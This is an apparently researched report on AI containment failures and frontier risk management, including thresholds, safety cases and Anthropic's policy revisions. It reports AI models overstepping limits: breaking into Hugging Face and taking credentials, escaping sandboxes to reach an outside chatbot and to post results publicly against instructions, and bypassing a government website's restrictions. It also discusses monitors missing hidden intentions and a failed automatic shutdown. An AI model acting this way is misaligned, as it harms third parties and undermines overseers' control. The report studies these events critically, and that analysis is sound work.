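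Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced on 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, three days before OpenAI's alert and without knowing whose agent it was. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) says that Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on their own systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, traced the break-in to its own models the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had to defend itself, because the shutdown came after the worst of the damage to it.

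The models obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, along with credentials for some of its internal systems. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the problem sooner. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, were not running on these tests. The company also left off the classifiers that stop its public models from attempting risky hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. It later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That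 estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

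The test's design increased the pressure on the sandbox. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution, and the models rarely gave up. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it has been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

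On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning after it had ended. The pause was planned, so it provides little evidence of how fast the company could stop a model in an emergency. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The pause gave staff time to strengthen the research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend the monitoring. Smaller training runs continued afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their work but neither was stopping.

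On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, an internal research model got past the network restrictions on its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. As noted earlier, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed, so staff had to end the run manually. It reports no damage to the chatbot or its owner.

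OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company said it would resume only after confirming that its fixes worked and running more simulated attacks. It abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with better alignment training. It introduced offline training and a central halt system later that autumn.

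Between July and September, OpenAI's detection time fell from weeks to minutes. This is progress, although the two cases differ too much for a precise comparison. But faster detection exposed a weakness in the next step, the automatic stop, which had never had to work against a breach like this one. A company can find such weaknesses before a real breach if it regularly practises stopping its own systems, just as hospitals test their backup generators.

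TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, but Axios reports that they didn't technically escape from a sandbox, because they had accidentally been given internet access, a mistake that can be explained without any proof about superintelligence.

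These incidents don't show how often containment fails, because nobody has published how many comparable jobs stayed within their limits. But it failed several times within a few months at two of the best-funded AI companies. Most of the causes were ordinary problems that organisations can fix, such as missing monitors, a warning that didn't reach the right people and a stop mechanism that didn't work. Previously unknown software flaws are harder to deal with, and models that are better at finding them will make every sandbox that depends on complicated software harder to secure.

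### Giving up containment by choice

Developers also remove barriers on purpose when they release a model. If customers use it through the developer's own servers, the developer can still monitor them, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted access. It could do this because it had the only authorised copies of the weights.

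Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again contain the model, regardless of what it learns later. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to take down theirs, but it can't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. The built-in safeguards may still deter casual misuse, but skilled users can remove them.

Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends partly on who would have obtained similar abilities anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer's choice between keeping an AI model under control and releasing its weights. If the developer withholds the model, attackers and defenders each look for a substitute, such as a competitor's model or, for attackers, a stolen one. Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year. The probability that a group still has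 none after t years is then e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Immediate release would give everyone access, adding 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. On these figures, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic criminals, who have little chance of finding a substitute on their own, would gain almost 100 points.

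A compromise is to give selected defenders the model before everyone else. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they have their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the developer publishes after τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

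Suppose defenders need six months on average to patch, so μ is 2, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. A six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time, and a one-year head start about 64%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 68% of the time, because attackers may find a substitute before defenders patch. Faster patching would therefore help more than a very long head start.

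The rates are assumed rather than measured, and Commey finds that each of the model's four release policies is best under some of them. The model also takes the severity of catastrophic outcomes as an input, so it can't be used to determine how much weight to give tail risk. This matters a lot for open weights, because a developer that underestimates the danger can't undo the release. A developer that wrongly withholds an AI system can still publish it later, although defenders may have suffered attacks in the meantime that the system would have helped them prevent.

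The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for both sides. When OpenAI's staff made contact, Hugging Face was already using open-weight models to reconstruct the attack, so a defender benefited from the kind of release that makes containment impossible. But OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that broke in. Once such weights are public, the remaining barriers will be those around possible targets, such as banks, hospitals and power grids. The RAND researchers propose this kind of protection, which would have to work against every copy, including those run by people who want to cause harm.

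## How does adaptive risk management work?

A company that connects an AI system to live networks, or discovers a gap in its sandbox, must decide how much risk to accept. Adaptive risk management gives it a routine for making that decision. Aviation and nuclear power had such routines long before language models existed, and AI companies have adopted parts of them.

### The cycle in established standards

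The most general version is ISO 31000, an international standard for organisations of any kind. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the process into five stages. For the coding agent that maintains a payment system, they would look roughly like this:

1. Planning. The company decides what the agent is for, which systems it may touch and how much risk is acceptable.
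2. Identification. Staff list what could go wrong, what could cause it and which safeguards already exist.
3. Analysis. They estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
4. Evaluation. They compare those estimates with the limits from the planning stage and decide whether to accept the risk.
5. Mitigation. If the risk is too high, they reduce it until it is acceptable.

Monitoring continues throughout. If the logs show the agent deleting test data that nobody asked it to delete, staff add a new risk and go through the stages again. The company sets its limit before seeing the estimates because it would otherwise be tempted to choose a limit that it already meets.

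General-purpose AI complicates risk management from the planning stage. Most AI standards were written when a system had one narrow job, such as reading X-rays, and its maker could say what it was for. A general model has countless uses, and what it can do depends on the user's instructions and the tools it has. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. For AI, they give priority to a safety standard that counts only harm as risk. ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as anything uncertain that affects an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. Their focus on harm also leads them to leave out options such as transferring a risk to someone else, since an insurance policy would protect the company's finances without making the agent safer.

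### From a tolerance to a safeguard

The standards don't specify how an organisation should get from an acceptable level of risk to a particular safeguard. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for AI developers that begins with an explicit risk tolerance, ideally a number. In aviation, for example, the US regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. If the severity of a harm can't be quantified, a developer can describe a scenario and limit only its probability. One of the paper's examples is a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

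Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. They found no developer that had published one. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that company frameworks still typically lacked explicit numerical limits on risk. When a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders have to guess it from the safeguards the company chooses.

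Nobody can observe a 1% annual risk directly, so the method uses two kinds of measurement instead. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of users per month who get around a model's restrictions. The developer pairs each danger threshold with the level of protection required when a model reaches it. The risk tolerance and the danger threshold together determine the minimum protection.

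*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example of such a pair. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 on the RAND scale to keep the annual risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. The example omits the steps in between, but they might work like this. Suppose experts estimate that if criminals stole a model with this score, there would be a 20% chance of $500 million in damage within a year. To keep the overall risk within 1%, the developer must keep the annual chance of theft at or below 1% ÷ 20%, or 5%. Suppose also that the developer's existing security allows a 15% chance of theft and that level 3 would reduce this to 4%.

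| Illustrative case | Chance of theft in a year | Chance of $500 million damage after theft | Residual risk | Within the 1% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, existing security | 15% | 20% | 3% | No |
| First model, security level 3 | 4% | 20% | 0.8% | Yes |
| More capable model, security level 3 | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | No |

The third row shows why the process has to be a cycle. The security has not changed, but it is no longer good enough, because a theft would now be twice as likely to cause serious damage. The developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to 2.5%. If it can't, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can. Containment is one safeguard in this method, and the developer adjusts its strength as the estimate changes.

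The method depends on accurate estimates. If the experts' estimate is 20% but the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the residual risk in the second row lies between 0.2% and 2%, and the developer can't tell whether the risk is within its tolerance. The table also covers only theft. If misuse by paying customers added another 0.5%, the total would be about 1.3%, which is too high. Campos and colleagues suggest getting the estimates from structured surveys of experts, supported by measurements. But they concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance, because the field still knows too little about how the harms would happen.

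A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as a hacking test, is evidence that a model can't do much damage. Once a model scores highly, the developer needs positive evidence that it won't do damage. According to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated a method by early 2025 that could provide such evidence with high confidence for a large language model.

### If-then commitments

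AI companies mostly use a simpler version of the paired thresholds, called an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated threshold is reached. This is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve published company policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

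OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds for each type of risk it tracks. In hacking, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automatically carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. This makes sense because a model this capable could cause harm from inside the company's own research systems.

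These commitments are attractive because a company makes them before it has a finished product to sell, and because they spare it from imposing expensive safeguards on models that don't need them. But the wording leaves a lot to judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards would reduce the risk "sufficiently", senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

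It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. A test shows what the model did with one set of tools and instructions, and a determined user might get it to do more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of a model's ability. The company has sometimes applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, since a false alarm mostly results in some unnecessary protection.

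Early evidence that Astra might be OpenAI's first "Critical" model in hacking tested the commitment. The company slowed its research and strengthened its safeguards, as the framework would suggest. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was also rewriting the framework, which it considered out of date. A voluntary commitment can guide a company's decisions, but the company can revise it just as its models approach the threshold.

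### Why ability is not the same as risk

Two companies could have models with identical test scores and create very different risks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, separate the parts of the calculation that a score leaves out. For each type of attack, they write the expected harm in a year as

H = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage from a success. The risk that a model adds is the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

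The harm a model adds can change even when its test score stays the same. In a hypothetical case, public access to a model leads to 10,000 extra attacks a year, of which 2% succeed and cause $100,000 of damage each, so the added harm is $20 million. If the developer limits access to vetted customers and the number of extra attacks falls to 100, the added harm falls to $200,000. If the model stays public but potential victims repair their software so that only 0.5% of attacks succeed, the added harm is $5 million.

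Anterola and colleagues applied this calculation to a real level of ability. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their main assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service would give them, which implies that the public service would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The more useful result is a list of things nobody outside the companies can currently check, such as how often vetting lets a criminal through and how often misuse escapes the monitors.

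Thresholds based on test scores also go out of date. The best models now get about 93% on Cybench, so the 60% threshold in the fictional example would no longer distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues prefer a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. No model from before 2026 completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Results on this test improved by up to 59% when models could process 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. If a threshold doesn't specify how much computing the model may use, a company can therefore easily stay under it by testing with less.

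Companies don't agree on what a threshold should measure. OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its hacking threshold on how much expected harm the model would add, so the same model could cross one and not the other. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 had no threshold for hacking.

Even so, capability thresholds are practical because a developer can measure ability before release, when it has no data on attempts or damage. Anterola and colleagues themselves propose a minimum rule of this kind, under which any model that can reliably complete the simulated attack some of the time would need stronger safeguards. The rule doesn't depend on their dollar estimates. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any numerical minimum. A capability threshold seems to work well enough as a warning, but it is a poor guide to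 how much protection is enough, because that depends on who has access and how well the potential victims can defend themselves.

### Safety cases

A safety case can take these circumstances into account. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

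For the coding agent on its offline machine, the overall claim might be that it can maintain the payment code without endangering customers' money. One supporting claim would be that the agent can't reach the live database, which the company would show by testing the machine's connections. Another would be that engineers catch insecure code before they copy it across. To test this, the company might plant known faults in the agent's work and count how many the engineers find. If the company later moves the agent to the live network, the first supporting claim becomes false and the company needs a new safety case, even though the model hasn't changed.

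A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't start until it has shown that the danger is acceptably low. Under a capability threshold, the company can carry on until a test reveals a dangerous ability.

On 28 September 2026, during its second training pause of the year, OpenAI endorsed this approach for training as well as release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

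*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team makes its case, another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk. The team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the case, such as a security hole, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

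The dissenting report is a good idea, because people who have spent months on a training run are badly placed to see flaws in their argument for it. But everyone with a veto works for a company that profits from the run going ahead. The guidelines also let internal auditors check the evidence, which helps only if the auditors are willing to contradict the company's leaders. OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice when it published them.

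### What the law requires

Parts of this system are now law in the European Union and California. The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and imposes safety obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how to meet them. According to Bengio and colleagues, it covers testing, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

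California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of materially contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but, as Anterola and colleagues point out, sets no minimum standard for all developers. A company with a lenient framework can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

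OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules, so it gives an idea of what they lead to in practice. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model's residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't release it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. That record is close to a short safety case. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate such decisions before a release.

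The United States had no equivalent federal law by the autumn of 2026. In September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements tied to models' abilities, and said it would support state laws until then.

### One turn of the cycle

The clearest public example of the whole cycle comes from a model OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when a limited number of employees began using the model under monitoring.

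OpenAI had put the model through its usual tests, which suited models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got past its sandbox and posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for open posting, and the model wrongly followed those rules over the instruction to keep the results internal.

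OpenAI's existing safeguards checked actions individually, so over a long task each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something no employee would have approved. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

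OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

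This is good evidence that the cycle can find and fix problems that tests have missed, but weaker evidence that the model is now safe. OpenAI gave no detection rates, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour because the model's choices are partly random. The replayed cases were also failures the safeguards were designed to catch, so they reveal little about new kinds of failure. The improvements also did not protect the whole company. On the day OpenAI published this account, it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, which had been running in hacking tests without its reasoning monitors.

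### What the method depends on

The cycle worked for the long-running model because minor failures came first. Employees saw it ignore restrictions in ways that did little damage, so they learned what to look for. Risk management depends on such warnings, which are available only if dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form and somebody is watching. An agent that had never damaged a backup before destroying all of them would give no such warning.

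The company and everyone else must also be able to survive the failures. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public post, but other participants had already copied the method and used it in record-breaking entries, including one by a rival company's model. OpenAI couldn't reverse that, but it hardly mattered because the post contained only a better way to train a small language model. If the model had published its own weights instead, OpenAI would have learned the same lesson, but no later safeguard could have undone the damage.

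Finally, people need enough time to act on a warning. Suppose a company tests its model every three months and needs two months to build a new safeguard. A dangerous ability that appears just after one test could go unprotected for five months. If the company suspends use when the next test reveals the ability, the gap is three months, the same as if it could build the safeguard immediately. Campos and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. They also recommend doing most of the preparation before the final training run begins, because strong security can take a long time to build and the company is not yet under pressure to meet a release date. They want monitoring to start during training, because a model could escape its developer's control before anyone has decided to release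 it.

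## Should safety limits be fixed in advance or revised as evidence comes in?

Companies that manage risk adaptively can revise both their safeguards and the rules that require them. Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), eight times since September 2023. It was the first such framework published by an AI company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy's history is the best evidence so far on whether a company can keep to limits it set in advance.

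### The 2023 promise

Anthropic loosely modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels, the US standards for laboratories that handle microbes. Staff can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench at level 1, but they need a sealed level 4 laboratory to handle the Ebola virus. A laboratory is not supposed to work with a microbe unless it has the facilities that microbe requires.

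Anthropic's counterparts were AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, which in Anthropic's view included its own models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously at a low level. Each level set standards for protecting a model's weights and releasing the model. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before reaching ASL-3.

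These if-then commitments required Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the level it had reached. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy also ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for Anthropic's own.

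The biosafety analogy caused trouble later because an AI developer has to train a model before it can find out what the model can do, and even then its tests may not settle the question. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it has ordered before anyone opens the container. Anthropic also wrote its own levels, decided which one applied and could rewrite them, whereas outside authorities set the biosafety levels.

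Anthropic began loosening its promise to pause well before 2026. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, replaced that promise with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic also widened the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

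Some of the changes corrected small practical mistakes. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online notes on past revisions that it once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Other changes narrowed what Anthropic had to achieve. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

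### What version 3.0 replaced it with

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped what remained of the promise to pause and separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists both side by side for four kinds of danger.

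| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
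| Having enough access and skill to sabotage high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly accelerating research, including AI research | Pursue security projects, log all critical development work and accept external review | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own leaders and the models themselves |

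Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. A limited promise to delay remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

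The rewrite also introduced two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explain why it went ahead with them. If that explanation relies partly on other companies' models already being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

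Anthropic has made four smaller revisions since. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and later versions adjusted the thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research. On a page updated on 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

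### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if everyone held back but may lose by holding back alone. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful may set the pace, and the careful company may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.

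This argument depends on how much riskier a careless company would be and how much a pause would reduce a careful company's chance of leading. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe is 2% likely if a careful company builds the most advanced systems and 10% likely if a careless one does. If the careful company has a 60% chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%. If it pauses and its chance of leading falls to 30%, the risk rises to 7.6%.

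But a pause might also alarm governments into acting. If q is the probability that it leads to rules that cut the risk to 1%, pausing is safer when q × 1% + (1 − q) × 7.6% is less than 5.2%, so q must be above about 36%. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks a lone pause would be unlikely to produce such a response in the current political climate. He expects it would make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

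The gap between 2% and 10% matters just as much. If all the companies were equally careful, it wouldn't matter which one led, so none would have this reason to stay in front. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one, so competitors could all use the argument to keep going, even if each would prefer a general slowdown.

Karnofsky's second reason is that the thresholds proved much less clear than hoped. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The early designers had imagined that when a model crossed a threshold, the company would know to stop and governments would be convinced of the danger. In practice, a company could spend years unable to show that its model was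 either safe or dangerous.

The same problem affected the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

Those subjective judgements then became harder to trust, because declaring that a model had reached the next level would have badly hurt Anthropic. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought the company couldn't achieve in time without pausing or slowing down drastically. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Such pressure is a serious objection to fixed limits when the company they would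 hurt also interprets the tests.

He does credit the old policy with pushing many separate teams to make Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. He is less sure about the emphasis on preventing the theft of model weights, which may have drawn effort away from ordinary security. The events of 2026 give this concern some support, since the unauthorised access during Anthropic's tests resulted from an accidental internet connection rather than stolen weights.

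### What the critics objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, partly agrees. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. He doesn't think the company should have stuck to a senseless pause just because it had said it would. But he objects that people relied on the promise, and he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right.

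Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, says that its staff told him on more than a dozen occasions that its safety policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. When people questioned whether Anthropic would really pause, some employees dismissed the doubts by pointing to the text. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the early text and many staff statements made the commitments sound much more binding than they were, which he calls poor judgement. The written policy always allowed for revision, so whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how much weight one gives those assurances.

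Mowshowitz also doubts that goals can replace promises. In his view, people's anger at broken commitments enforced them, and Anthropic has treated that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. Karnofsky replies that missing a public goal still embarrasses a company and its managers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides a little evidence for this. It reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months ahead of its target. But Anthropic wanted to reach this goal anyway, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do when safety conflicts with a release.

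Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without a clear trigger, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A company might find each step only slightly riskier than the last and never see a need to stop.

Williams and Freund shared many of these worries. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, far better than a published report can. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

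After comparing the alternatives, Williams and Freund became more favourable to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it thought this would make things worse. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have encouraged it to play down the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund consider the third option, dropping the promise openly and offering something in return, the best of the three. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, and that no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

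Williams and Freund's conclusion depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy. If they are right about that, the company gave up little protection. Someone who thought there was even a moderate chance of a pause should be less satisfied with reports and goals. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Neither promise would have required it to let a competitor take the lead.

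### How frameworks change between versions

Anthropic at least announced the end of its promise. Zhu tried to measure how often companies change their commitments without making this clear. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the individual commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how strong the duty was. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of the revision would know about it.

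Companies had published such an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They did not mention 118 of these (30%). For another 134 (34%), they mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Zhu's strict measure counts both groups as silent, which gives the study's main figure of 64%.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. On the strict measure, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The difference almost disappears if one counts only changes that companies didn't mention at all. Companies seem to be vaguer about loosening their rules than about tightening them, but not much more likely to leave the change unmentioned.

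The 75% figure can mislead because it excludes 173 newly added commitments. Including them reduces the loosened share to just under half. Anthropic's version 3.0 also mixed loosening with additions. Zhu found that it loosened 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

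Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds less precise when revising it. The earlier version referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to acceleration from historical rates, although the company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". An outsider would have much more trouble checking the second version than the first.

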